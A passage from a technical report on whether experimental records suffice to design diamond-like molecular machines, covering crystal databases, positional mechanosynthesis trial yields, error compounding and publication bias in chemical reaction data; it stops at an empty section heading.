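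The CSD supplies the first kind of data, structures, very well, but it has limitations that matter for machine parts. X-rays scatter from electrons, and hydrogen has only one, so X-ray studies locate hydrogen atoms less accurately than carbon atoms. Neutron studies locate hydrogen much more accurately, but they account for only 2,732 entries. About 29% of entries contain disorder, which usually means that some atoms occupy different positions in different parts of the crystal. Each entry also shows that someone made the compound, but the database does not record attempts that produced something else, or molecules too reactive to crystallise.

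Covalent organic frameworks, or COFs, look closer to the goal because covalent bonds run through the whole solid. In COF-300, for example, carbon atoms with four rigid arms are connected in the same pattern as the atoms in diamond, but by long rods instead of single bonds. Far fewer COFs are known than molecules in the CSD. One release of Materials Cloud's *CURATED covalent organic frameworks database* lists 324 taken from the literature, 308 of them with geometries adjusted by DFT.

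Many of these structures are also less certain. Most COFs form as powders, and a powder gives a blurred diffraction pattern that several structures may fit. Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond PXRD Pattern Matching*, describes two groups that combined the same pair of building blocks and got almost identical powder patterns. One group reported flat layers and the other a three-dimensional network. Nguyen doubts the three-dimensional version, partly because the gas measurements indicate smaller pores than the model has. He also warns that one common fitting method uses no atomic positions, so a good fit confirms the size of the repeating unit but doesn't confirm where the atoms are.

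In 2018, chemists first grew crystals of covalent organic frameworks (COFs) large enough for X-ray diffraction, as *Single-crystal x-ray diffraction structures of covalent organic frameworks* reports. They added aniline, a small molecule that competes for the same bonding sites. Bonds then form and break repeatedly, which slowly corrects wrong connections in the crystal. The largest COF-300 crystals took 80 days to reach a tenth of a millimetre.

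This cure depends on bonds that can break and re-form. Chen, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Single crystal covalent organic frameworks*, count about thirty kinds of bond that chemists have used to link COFs, and only the three most reversible have given single crystals directly. Chemists can convert some links into tougher ones once the crystal exists. The carbon–carbon bonds in a diamond-like part are not reversible under ordinary conditions. Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025) make the same point about silicon in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*, where they say that an atom in a strongly bonded solid generally has to go in the right place on first contact. So the materials that yield good structures most easily are those whose chemistry is least like that needed for diamond-like machine parts.

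On-surface synthesis comes closer in its methods. Researchers deposit molecules on a clean metal crystal in vacuum, heat them until they join, and inspect the products with an STM or AFM. In 2010 Jinming Cai and colleagues made graphene ribbons this way on gold. At about 200 °C the precursor molecules lost bromine and linked into chains, and at about 400 °C the chains lost hydrogen and flattened. The shape of the precursor determined the ribbon's width and edge structure with atomic precision.

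The images show structures and, to some extent, reaction outcomes, since wrongly joined molecules stay on the surface and can be counted. The results are scattered through journal articles, with no common archive like the CSD, so it is hard to say how many there are. Nearly all the products are flat, and the metal underneath often takes part in the reaction.

### Machines that already work

Data on finished devices come mainly from the kinds of synthetic machines recognised by the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a rotaxane, a ring-shaped molecule sits on a rod with bulky groups at both ends that keep it from slipping off. A trigger such as a change in acidity can move the ring from one station on the rod to another. In 2004 Jovica Badjić and colleagues joined three such rods and rings into a lift whose platform moves by about 0.7 nanometres. They estimated that it could exert up to 200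 piconewtons, roughly a fourteenth of the peak pull between Zhang's silicon tip and bare diamond.

Ben Feringa's rotary motors turn in one direction through a repeating cycle of four steps, two driven by light and two by heat. In 2008 his group reported a version capable of about a million turns a second. Researchers can work out the energy barriers of the heat-driven steps by timing them. By a common rule of thumb, a step that takes a microsecond at room temperature has a barrier of about 0.4 electronvolts.

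These machines therefore provide all four kinds of data, including the last, which does not exist for diamond-like machinery. But they are floppy, and most work in solution, where solvent molecules constantly strike them and carry away their heat. Chemists also usually observe trillions at once and report an average. A rotaxane's behaviour would be little help in predicting whether a stiff shaft seizes in a stiff sleeve.

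### Coverage

A designer needs good coverage, meaning measured examples that are close to the intended design, so counting entries is a bad way to compare these records. Ten structures very similar to the design may give better coverage than a million that differ from it in some important way. Closeness depends on the elements, bonds, surroundings and strain, and on whether the atoms are at rest, reacting or sliding. It makes sense to judge a design by the essential feature with the worst coverage, because one unexpected reaction can ruin a part.

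Freitas, Merkle and others designed the germanium tool from the imagined assembly step. The Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface* reports that in a simulation published in 2006, which used over 100,000 hours of processor time, the tool successfully placed its carbon pair at both room temperature and 80 kelvin.

| Feature | Closest measurement | What differs |
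|---|---|---|
| Carbon cage of the tool | X-ray structures of adamantane and larger diamondoids | Very little |
| Germanium–carbon bonds | X-ray structures of stable germanium compounds | The loaded tool is much more reactive |
| Target surface | STM and AFM images of the (100) face | The simulation used a different face, (110) |
| Carbon pair once in place | AFM images of ribbons on bare (100) | Different face, and no tool put the pairs there |
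| Force during contact | 2.7 nanonewtons between a silicon tip and bare (100) | Different element and face, and no transfer of carbon |
| Success rate on diamond | None | |
| Life of the tool over many cycles | None | |

The top rows of the table are well covered by data, but the last two are empty and would stay empty even if the CSD gained another million crystal structures.

The designer could do better by having the tool work on the hydrogenated (100) face instead. The target would then be a site with two neighbouring hydrogen atoms missing, which Sung and colleagues have imaged. They have also imaged a carbon pair bonded to this face, with a hydrogen atom on each carbon. Cowie and colleagues' experiments on silicon would then offer some guide to success and failure. An AI that planned its work around the existing experimental record would presumably make many choices like this, though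 each one narrows what it can build.

### Does organic chemistry already cover the parts?

An optimist could argue that this test is too strict, because atoms respond mainly to their near neighbours and organic chemistry has explored those arrangements for two centuries. Adamantane's bonds match diamond's, and even the unusual paired atoms on bare diamond have a bond length similar to benzene's. If a bearing contains no new local pattern, its 206 atoms are a new arrangement of well-understood pieces, much as a new protein is a new arrangement of amino acids.

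A rough count supports this reply. If a carbon atom has four single bonds and each neighbour can be carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, silicon or germanium, there are only 70 combinations of neighbours. When all four neighbours are carbon, including the next layer of atoms gives 73,815 combinations. The CSD contains far more atoms than that, 126 million, but chemists have made some of these combinations very often and others never.

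Fukuda and colleagues' calculations allow a more direct check of how local the chemistry is. They compared the energy of two silicon atoms close together on bare diamond with that of two atoms far apart. When the atoms were on adjacent sites, bonding to each other lowered their energy by 0.79 electronvolts. With one empty site between them, the difference was only 0.035 electronvolts, within the margin chemists call chemical accuracy. This suggests that a designer has to know what occupies the next site but can mostly ignore the one beyond it.

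Existing data are probably adequate for stable structures at rest, and a designer could use them to draw the interior of a molecular bearing with some confidence. They are much less adequate for reactions. Molecules in a crystal have settled into an energy minimum and stayed there long enough for someone to grow the crystal and measure it, whereas a tool transferring a carbon pair is near the top of an energy barrier, with bonds half broken. Organic chemists have a great deal of evidence about such states from reaction rates and products, but nearly all of it comes from molecules that, unlike a tool fixed to a stiff arm, were free to approach each other from any side and leave by the easiest route.

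## Reactions steered by position: the experiments so far

In 2001, Richard Smalley raised two objections to Drexler's machines in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. The "fat fingers" objection is that a reaction site has no room for the manipulators, and the "sticky fingers" objection is that atoms would stick to them. Two years later, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange of letters between the two men in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). After this exchange, experiments could help to settle the argument.

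Drexler replied that his proposals did not use fingers. A tool would hold a reactive molecule, and the bonds between its atoms would keep them in place. Controlling the molecule's position would prevent most side reactions by keeping it away from everything except the intended site. With well-chosen reactants, he expected around a million steps per second, each as reliable as a switching operation in a computer.

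Smalley agreed that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want." The atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and he did not think a few mechanical movements could guide them along it. He thought the tool would have to be something like an enzyme, which would need a liquid around it. Drexler had said that a designer who got the wrong product could change the positions, the reactants or the neighbouring groups, or choose another target. Smalley doubted that more than "a very, very short list" of conditions and targets would ever work reliably.

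Smalley was therefore predicting both a low yield and a narrow range of workable reactions. Neither man cited any success rates.

### Experiments before 2025

Earlier in 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan had reported removing a chosen silicon atom from a silicon surface by gently pressing the tip of an AFM against it, and filling a gap in the surface with a single atom. They applied no voltage, so only the force from the tip moved the atoms. *Mechanical Atom Manipulation and Artificial Nanostructuring at Low Temperature* (Oyabu, Custance and colleagues, 2006) attributes the control to the short-range chemical force between the last atom of the tip and the surface.

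In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues did something similar at room temperature. They pressed a tip carrying silicon atoms against a layer of tin on silicon until the outermost tip atom and the tin atom beneath it swapped places. According to Foresight Institute's *Mechanosynthesis with AFM as a step toward advanced nanotechnology*, simulations showed that at the key moment the two atoms have equal numbers of bonds to their surroundings, so neither belongs to the tip or the surface. The team wrote the symbol "Si" with twelve silicon atoms, about ten times faster than earlier researchers who moved atoms sideways. They also reproduced the exchange on other semiconductor surfaces, according to Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS, 2008).

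The next advance was a way to put single hydrogen atoms back on a silicon surface. Researchers who build electronics on hydrogen-covered silicon draw patterns by removing single hydrogen atoms with a voltage, which leaves dangling bonds. In 2017 the yield of this method was still only 80% to 90%, so they wanted a way to correct errors. *Atomic White-Out* (Huff, Labidi and colleagues, 2017), from the University of Alberta, and *Passivation of dangling bonds on hydrogenated Si(100)-2×1* (Pavliček, Majzik and colleagues, 2017), from IBM in Zurich, both described one in June of that year. Each group brought a tip carrying one hydrogen atom close to a chosen dangling bond at zero voltage, and the hydrogen transferred to the silicon and capped the bond.

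Two laboratories have independently carried out this positional reaction. Both reported that it was reliable enough to use routinely, but neither gave a success rate. Huff and colleagues did count the outcomes of the preceding step, in which a voltage pulse removed a hydrogen atom from the surface. The atom ended up on the end of the tip about half the time and nearby on the surface in 30% of cases. They could not find it in the other 20%.

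The main difficulty was the tip. Huff and colleagues explain that its structure before it picks up a hydrogen atom is never exactly the same twice, and they suspect this is why the hydrogen jumped at varying distances. They could also pull hydrogen off the surface mechanically, but this often altered the tip or removed several atoms at once. Pavliček and colleagues found that bringing a bare silicon tip too close to a dangling bond typically damaged both tip and surface. Because tips differ and can change during use, a success rate measured with one tip would be of little help in predicting the rate with another.

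Other researchers have used a tip to make carbon–carbon bonds, mainly with electrons. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used electrons from an STM tip to break iodine off two molecules on copper, pushed the remaining pieces together and joined them with more electrons. In 2019 Katharina Kaiser and colleagues made a ring of 18 carbon atoms by using voltage pulses to strip chemical groups from a larger molecule. The 18 carbon atoms were already connected in the starting molecule, so the tip did not have to position any of them.

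### Inverted-mode STM

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, approached the tip problem by turning the microscope around. In an ordinary STM a sharp tip of unknown structure scans a flat surface. In the company's version the moving part is broad and flat, and the sharp points are identical molecules standing on the surface opposite. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle of the Nanofactory Collaboration are among the authors of the company's papers. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, describe the procedure:

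1. The researchers etch a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall and heat it to 1,200 °C for five minutes. Its point becomes blunt and ends in a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. This terrace is the workpiece, and for some experiments they cover it with hydrogen.
2. They scatter tool molecules thinly over a second piece of silicon. Each tool has 49 atoms and resembles the germanium tool from the imagined assembly step, but with three legs that bond to the silicon. An iodine atom caps its carbon pair so that the pair does not react too early.
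3. They scan the pyramid across the molecules. Each upright molecule is much sharper than the terrace, so it produces an image of the terrace.
4. They raise the voltage over one molecule until its iodine atom comes off, leaving a carbon atom with an unpaired electron. The image suddenly shifts in height and becomes less sharp. Ultraviolet light, which breaks carbon–iodine bonds, has the same effect, so the interpretation is probably right.
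5. They line up this molecule with the target, set the voltage to zero and move the two surfaces closer together, by 0.2 nanometres on the first attempt. Then they withdraw and scan again. If nothing has changed, they repeat the approach 0.05 nanometres deeper.
6. Once the image changes, they move the pyramid over an unused molecule and inspect the result.

Chemists make the tools in bulk and check their structure with standard laboratory methods, so the researchers know which molecules they are using. They can also examine one site with several tools. However, not every molecule stands upright, and the company does not yet understand why only some give good images of a hydrogen-covered terrace. The researchers choose the ones that do.

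### Hydrogen: 27 out of 28, or 20

The first reaction removed a hydrogen atom from the terrace. The company's calculations give a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts when the surfaces are 0.1 nanometres too far apart, which is too high to cross at the experiment's temperature of 4 kelvin. Moving the surfaces closer removes the barrier, and the hydrogen crosses to the tool.

The tool removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. In the other trial the tool broke between approaches, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area.

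The figure of 27 out of 28 measures how reliable the chemistry is, but the aim was much less reliable. According to the supplementary data, the hydrogen came from the intended position in only 20 of the 27 successful trials. When the researchers then tried to remove a second atom across the trough between two rows, all 24 trials removed one atom, and 21 removed the right one. The chance of removing both atoms from the right places would be about 63%. These were early tests, and Barrera and colleagues show that scanning can move a dangling bond to the neighbouring position, which would repair some of the misses.

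### Carbon: four steps and eight atoms

Cowie and colleagues used the same tool to add a pair of carbon atoms. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of a trough, usually with voltage pulses, and then brought the carbon pair up to the gap. When they withdrew the tool, the germanium–carbon bond broke and the pair stayed behind, bonded to silicon on both sides of the trough. This happened in 93% of 197 trials, although the company calculated that the energies of the bond that had to break and the bond that had to hold were within about 0.06 electronvolts of each other.

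The researchers could place a second carbon pair beside the first. They could also bring a fresh tool up to a pair already on the surface, and the new carbon atoms joined the old ones to make a chain of four. They did this to two neighbouring pairs in turn and made two parallel four-carbon chains. In another experiment they placed nine separate pairs in the shape of an X. The separate pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

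Across the four steps, 24 of the 351 trials failed, and the researchers could explain some of the failures. In nine trials the tool took a neighbouring hydrogen atom instead of delivering its carbon, and in one it probably pulled out a silicon atom. Another eleven trials left unexplained features that each appeared only once. In the last step, one wrong carbon structure appeared more than once. The researchers suggest that either the tool or the new chain, as it settled, may have bonded to the neighbouring chain.

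A trial counts as a success if the images look right, so the yields depend on reading the images correctly. The evidence for the two-carbon structure is good. Its image closely matches a simulated one, other known arrangements have the wrong symmetry, and the tool's image changes in a repeatable way when it loses its carbon. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) reports that company researchers also made the same structure by firing electrons at small hydrocarbon molecules on bare silicon. The four-carbon chain is less certain because nobody had reported it before, and its simulated image has a dark line that does not appear in the real one. Cowie and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the microscope's limited resolution. They also calculate that the alternative arrangements are more than 2 electronvolts higher in energy.

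### Silicon: changing one atom in the tool

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the germanium tool on bare silicon, without hydrogen or a prepared gap. The tool left its carbon pair in only 107 of 197 trials (about 54%), and in many others it pulled out a silicon atom. Because the researchers could not predict the results, they could aim for a particular arrangement only if it took about five steps or fewer.

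They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool never left its carbon behind. It removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The researchers used it to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten atoms one after another.

These perfect scores show which reaction took place, a weaker result than removing exactly the intended atoms every time. During the patterning, a pull sometimes dislodged a second silicon atom and left it loose on the surface. In one such case, another tool removed the stray atom, which Blue and colleagues call a preliminary form of error correction.

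### Who was right?

These results contradict Smalley's prediction about yield. On a prepared site, the intended reaction happens more than nine times in ten, in a vacuum and without enzymes or liquid. The tool has no separate finger for each atom, and it releases its carbon. Drexler's advice to change the conditions also worked. Preparing the site raised the yield of carbon placement from 54% to 93%, and changing the tool made it remove silicon every time.

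*Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary on a cryonics website, concludes that fat and sticky fingers have proved to be design problems in these limited systems rather than fundamental prohibitions. Its author is not neutral, hoping that such tools will one day repair frozen patients, but this conclusion follows from the data.

Smalley's prediction about range is still open. The reactions that work include capping silicon with hydrogen, uncapping it, exchanging silicon for tin, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair and extending it to a chain of four. The list is still short, and none of these reactions closes a ring of carbon atoms or builds a cage. Drexler's forecast has not come true either, because a step that fails once in fifteen attempts is far less reliable than a computer's switches.

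### The published trials

The table gives every success rate in the three papers on inverted-mode STM.

| Reaction | Trials | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 28 | 20 (27 counting the wrong atom) | 71% |
| Remove a second one across the trough | 24 | 21 (24 counting the wrong atom) | 88% |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 197 | 184 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 73 | 71 | 97% |
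| Extend one pair to four carbons | 49 | 45 | 92% |
| Extend the neighbouring pair | 32 | 27 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 197 | 107 | 54% |
| Remove silicon at 4 kelvin | 63 | 63 | 100% |
| Remove silicon at 77 kelvin | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| **Total** | **763** | | |

Including the earlier experiments would add some successes but no comparable yields, so the quantitative public record of reactions steered by position comes to fewer than 800 trials. The Protein Data Bank held about 330 structures for each of these trials in March 2026. At its 2025 rate, it adds 763 structures in about two weeks. UniProt's archive has more than a million protein sequences for each trial.

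The two records can't be compared directly because a protein structure gives the positions of thousands of atoms, whereas a trial mostly shows which of a few outcomes occurred. But each trial provides evidence about a tool making or breaking a chosen bond, which the protein archives lack. The trial counts also include failures, which makes them more useful than a list of successes.

The lack of variety is a bigger problem than the small number of trials. All 763 used silicon as the workpiece and one of two closely related tools, each ending in the same pair of carbon atoms. Repeating a trial makes the estimate of its yield more certain but doesn't show what would happen with a different tool or surface. A model trained on this record would have only nine sets of conditions to learn from.

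### How errors add up

To make the two four-carbon chains, the researchers need four carbon transfers in a row to succeed. If failures are independent, the chance is

184/197 × 71/73 × 45/49 × 27/32 ≈ 0.70.

With so few trials of the later steps, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 55% to 80%. The estimate also applies only if both gaps in the hydrogen are already in the right place. If the researchers made the gaps mechanically, at the yields in the table and without correcting any misses, the whole sequence would succeed just over a quarter of the time.

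A useful machine part would take far more steps. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, a sequence of 1,000 steps would succeed 37% of the time. The four carbon steps on hydrogen-covered silicon had an average yield of 93.2%. At that yield, the chance of completing 1,000 steps would be about 10⁻³¹, so nobody could build such a part without correcting mistakes.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of failures can be found and undone, after which the researchers try the step again. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the step eventually succeeds with probability

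P = p / (1 − (1 − p)f).

The chance of completing 1,000 steps is then P¹⁰⁰⁰:

| Failures that can be undone | 93.2% per attempt | 99.9% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 10⁻³¹ | 37% |
| 90% | 0.07% | 90% |
| 99% | 48% | 99% |

Repairing failed steps can therefore matter more than the initial yield. A 1,000-step part would be more likely to succeed with today's carbon chemistry and a 99% repair rate than with a 99.9% yield per step and no repairs.

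Inverted-mode STM is well suited to finding mistakes because researchers inspect the site after every step, and they can undo some of the mistakes they find. The 2017 experiments showed how to cap an unwanted dangling bond, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom. But no one has reported removing a misplaced carbon pair and trying again, which is the repair that carbon building needs most. Some failures would be very hard to undo, such as when a broken tool stripped hydrogen from a large area.

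The calculation also assumes that every step is equally difficult. Of the four carbon steps on hydrogen-covered silicon, the one at the most crowded site had the lowest yield, 84%. This could be chance, since there were only 32 trials, but the wrong structure that kept appearing there probably involved the neighbouring chain. Most atoms in a real part would have close neighbours, so yields may be lower there than at isolated sites.

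### From silicon to diamond

No one has reported a comparable success rate for adding carbon to diamond with a tool. Diamond should be easier in some ways. A carbon pair would bond more strongly to diamond than to silicon, which should make it easier for the germanium tool to release the pair, and a surface carbon atom would be much harder to pull out by accident. But the flat terrace forms because silicon atoms move around at 1,200 °C. Atoms on diamond move much less, so a diamond workpiece would probably need a different method to form a flat terrace. The workpiece would also have to conduct electricity.

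The longest chain built with the tools is four carbon atoms long and lies across a trough in the silicon. The bearing from *Nanosystems*, by comparison, has 206 atoms in stiff, closed rings.

Each tool works only once. After delivering its carbon, it ends in a reactive germanium atom, and the researchers move on to a fresh molecule. A part that took 1,000 steps would need at least 1,000 tools. Drexler's factories and the cycle proposed by the Nanofactory Collaboration both depend on recharging tools for reuse, which CBN has not reported doing.

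All the hydrogen and carbon results were obtained at about 4 kelvin, where there is almost no heat to drive unwanted reactions. The silicon results at 77 kelvin are encouraging, and Sugimoto's exchanges worked at room temperature. Yields for carbon placement may still fall as the temperature rises, but nobody has published measurements of how they change.

The 763 trials also all come from one source. Blue and colleagues declare financial interests and patent filings, and the Canadian government helped fund the work. The researchers keep the underlying data private as company property, though other researchers may ask for more. Outsiders can't check how each image was classified or whether any trials were left out of the counts. None of this makes the results wrong, and the company did publish its off-target hydrogen results.

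As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no reports of another laboratory repeating the experiments and no detailed criticism of them. The public response has been mainly sympathetic commentary and press coverage, such as Posch's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026). The company had submitted its hydrogen paper for peer review, according to a conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues on adding and removing atoms with these tools. A laboratory with a low-temperature STM could try to repeat the work, since the company has published the etching and heating recipe for the pyramids and a patent describes how to make the germanium tool.

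## Failed and unreliable results in the chemical literature

CBN's papers on inverted-mode STM give the number of failed trials as well as successful ones, which is unusual in chemistry. The literature of ordinary chemistry is far larger than those 763 trials, but a designer using it would have to allow for three defects. Chemists leave most of their failures unpublished. Some published successes don't work when another laboratory tries them, or turn out to be something other than what was reported. And chemists use familiar reagents and conditions so often that nobody knows how well the alternatives would work.

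### Failures left in the notebook

In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College in Pennsylvania tested whether records of failed reactions were useful. They collected nearly 4,000 reactions, many of them unsuccessful, from a decade of their laboratory's work, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. In these reactions, chemists heat metal compounds and organic molecules called amines in water under pressure to try to form crystals. The researchers trained a model on the records and used it to predict conditions that would produce crystals with amines the laboratory had not tried. The predicted conditions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists, ChemistryViews reports.

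Supporters of publishing failures still cite this result, as *Scaling Science* (2026) does. The result shows that a model can learn from a notebook full of failures. But the 11-point gap is between the model and human chemists, so it doesn't show how the same model would have done without the failures.

Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*, tested how flaws in data affect models that predict a reaction's yield, the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum possible. They took data on four common organic reactions and deliberately added experimental error, discarded part of the sample or removed the negative results. Removing the negative results reduced accuracy the most and adding error reduced it the least, according to a press summary, *How clearer reporting of negative experimental results would improve reaction planning*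 (2022). All four reactions have plenty of data, so the effect on rarer reactions could be larger or smaller.

Records of successful reactions are also incomplete. Databases often list only the main product, as *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* points out, and some records also lack ingredients. *CompleteRXN* (2026) compares two programs that fill in the missing molecules in reactions from US patents. Both programs produced a balanced equation for 384,580 reactions, but their equations matched for only 70% of them, so at least one program is wrong about the rest.

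### How selection distorts the record

Suppose chemists attempt some type of reaction 1,000 times and succeed 500 times. If they publish 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures, the literature gains 450 successes and 25 failures. The published success rate is then 450/475, or about 95%, for a reaction that works half the time.

A model trained on these 475 records would learn to predict success. It would also look accurate, because researchers usually test a model on records held back from training. A model that always predicted success would be right 95% of the time on that test but only 50% of the time in the laboratory. The error grows when a plan has several steps. Ten such reactions in a row would seem to have a 58% chance of all succeeding, when the true chance is about 0.1%.

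If the true success rate is *p*, the odds of success in the published record are

published odds = [p / (1 − p)] × (0.90 / 0.05),

which is 18 times the true odds. Poor reactions gain the most:

| True success rate | Rate in the published record |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

The reactions stay in the same order, so a model could still predict which of two is more likely to work. Its predictions would be less precise because it has 25 failures to learn from instead of 500. Anyone who knew the factor of 18 could divide it out and recover the true rates.

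Published success rates rank reactions in the right order only if chemists publish the same share of failures for every kind of reaction, and they probably don't. Suppose a trusted reaction works 80% of the time, and chemists publish 20% of its failures because they are surprising. A speculative reaction works only 20% of the time, and chemists publish just 1% of its failures because nobody is surprised by them. If chemists publish 90% of the successes in both cases, the published success rate is 94.7% for the trusted reaction and 95.7% for the speculative one, so a model trained on these results would wrongly rank the speculative reaction higher.

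### Successes that do not hold up

The longest-running check on published chemistry comes from *Organic Syntheses*, a journal of detailed recipes founded in 1921. Before the journal publishes a recipe, a member of its editorial board must repeat the work in their own laboratory. Robert Bergman and Rick Danheiser reported in 2016 that the journal had rejected about 12% of submissions between 1982 and 2005 because the checkers could not reproduce the claimed results closely enough. The figure for 2010 to 2016 was 7.5%.

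Procedures in ordinary papers probably fail more often, since people who submit to *Organic Syntheses* know that someone will check their work and have to describe it in unusual detail. But a procedure that gives a 50% yield instead of the promised 80% may fail the check even though the reaction happens. A designer could trust most of the literature on whether a certain bond can form, but not on how often it forms.

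Unreliable results can have mundane causes. Chemistry World's *All Suzuki–Miyaura articles* includes a report of a reproducibility problem that chemists traced to solid sodium alkoxides, a family of common reagents. Sodium alkoxides react with carbon dioxide, and this change can spoil a later reaction or occasionally improve it.

Databases also introduce errors. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) examined 50 random entries from Reaxys, a commercial database, and 50 from a collection that software had extracted from US patents. About 10% of the Reaxys entries and as many as half of the patent entries had problems. With a sample of only 50, the true rate for Reaxys could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The patent errors are more worrying because most reaction models are trained on patent data.

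In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, which they described as new. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In 2024 Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the 43 products they counted as claimed successes and concluded that none was a new material. About two-thirds were probably known compounds. The predictions had put each element in its own place in the crystal, whereas in the known versions different elements share places at random. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but maintained that the A-Lab had shown what an autonomous laboratory could do.

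The critics appear to be right about novelty, and their objection is more troubling than a failed repeat. Another laboratory could follow the A-Lab's recipes exactly, get the same powders and X-ray patterns, and still assign the wrong structures. The two groups that reported different frameworks from almost identical powder patterns had the same difficulty determining structure.

### Popular conditions

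Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), also at Haverford, measured how narrow chemists' choices are in the same general family of crystals in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*. The Cambridge Structural Database had 5,010 structures in this family, made with 415 different amines, but 70 of those amines appeared in 79% of the structures.

To test whether the popular amines work better, the researchers bought 27 of them and 28 that chemists had seldom or never used, at similar prices. They ran about ten reactions with each amine, 548 in all, and chose the acidity and quantities at random within sensible limits. At least one good crystal grew with 17 of the popular amines (63%) and 21 of the others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the popular amines clearly had no great advantage.

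The group then trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 of the random ones. Despite the smaller training set, the best model trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time on 110 new reactions, compared with 69% for the best model trained on human choices.

Publishing every failed experiment would not have closed the gap, because the human-chosen reactions in this comparison already included the failures. The students who ran them had worked almost entirely at pH 8, and even a complete record of that work gives little information about reactions at other pH values. The two models disagreed about 23 of the new reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, and it was wrong about 16. Unpublished failures make a model predict success too often, while the students' habit of working at pH 8 made this one predict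 failure too often, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Structural biologists also choose experimental conditions out of habit. Jia and colleagues cite a finding that 36% of Protein Data Bank entries report using polyethylene glycol, a common additive, to grow the crystal. This has done little harm to structure prediction, presumably because a protein usually folds the same way whichever additive the crystallographer picks. But in a positional reaction, the designer needs to predict the conditions too.

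Beker and colleagues collected more than 10,000 published examples of the Suzuki coupling, one of the most popular reactions in organic chemistry, which uses palladium to join two carbon fragments. They trained models to predict which base and which solvent chemists had used. Always choosing the most common base was right 77% of the time, and their best model was right 81% of the time. For solvents, sorted into six groups, the figures were 30% and 52%. But these scores only measure how well a model predicts what chemists chose, and many chemists may have copied their choice from an earlier paper.

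They also ran a more useful test on 316 pairs of reactions that had the same starting materials but different conditions, and yields more than 10 percentage points apart. Three models published by other groups picked the better conditions in 35%, 47% and 51% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Newer models and databases

These studies are between four and ten years old, and methods have improved since then, but published failures are still scarce. The recent review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* lists this shortage as a known limitation, and *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes negative experiments as sparse. The second paper also cites a model that predicts yields almost perfectly on its developers' own benchmark, but warns that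 such data sets often cover narrow families of reactions, so a high score is weak evidence of performance on other reactions.

Franklin, Donaldson and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting Mechanistic Information from an Open Data Set* that chemists increasingly release open data from large screening campaigns, which run the same reaction under many conditions. These data sets should include more of the poor results, but they mostly cover the most popular reactions, such as the Suzuki coupling, so they do less to correct the bias caused by chemists' habit of choosing familiar reactions.

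*The Precursor Genome* (2026) is a data set of reactions between pairs of solid ingredients. Each pair was heated for only an hour, partly to record the pairs that failed or reacted slowly. The data set includes the raw X-ray pattern for every reaction, so outsiders can check what each product was.

Experiments on learning from failures have given more mixed results than the 2022 study might suggest. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on patents and trained it further on a narrow group of reactions. With only 22 successful examples, the model reached 55% accuracy after ordinary training and 59% with a method that also used 748 negative examples. With 220 successes, ordinary training reached 68%, while the method with the negative examples reached only 63%. In this test, adding about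 200 successes improved accuracy more than adding 748 failures. The negative examples were products that a prediction program had ruled out, so they were cleaner than real laboratory failures. On real screening data, the method improved accuracy by one to three percentage points.

A record of a failed reaction is also of little use without the conditions, because the reaction might work under different ones. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FREA*, asked two chemists to judge 93 reactions with a reported yield of zero. The chemists thought that 79 of them would work under other reasonable conditions. Training a model to treat all 93 as impossible would therefore teach it mostly false information.

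So the older findings mostly stand, with one amendment: failures help a model most when successes are scarce. That is the situation in mechanosynthesis.

### Unexplained images

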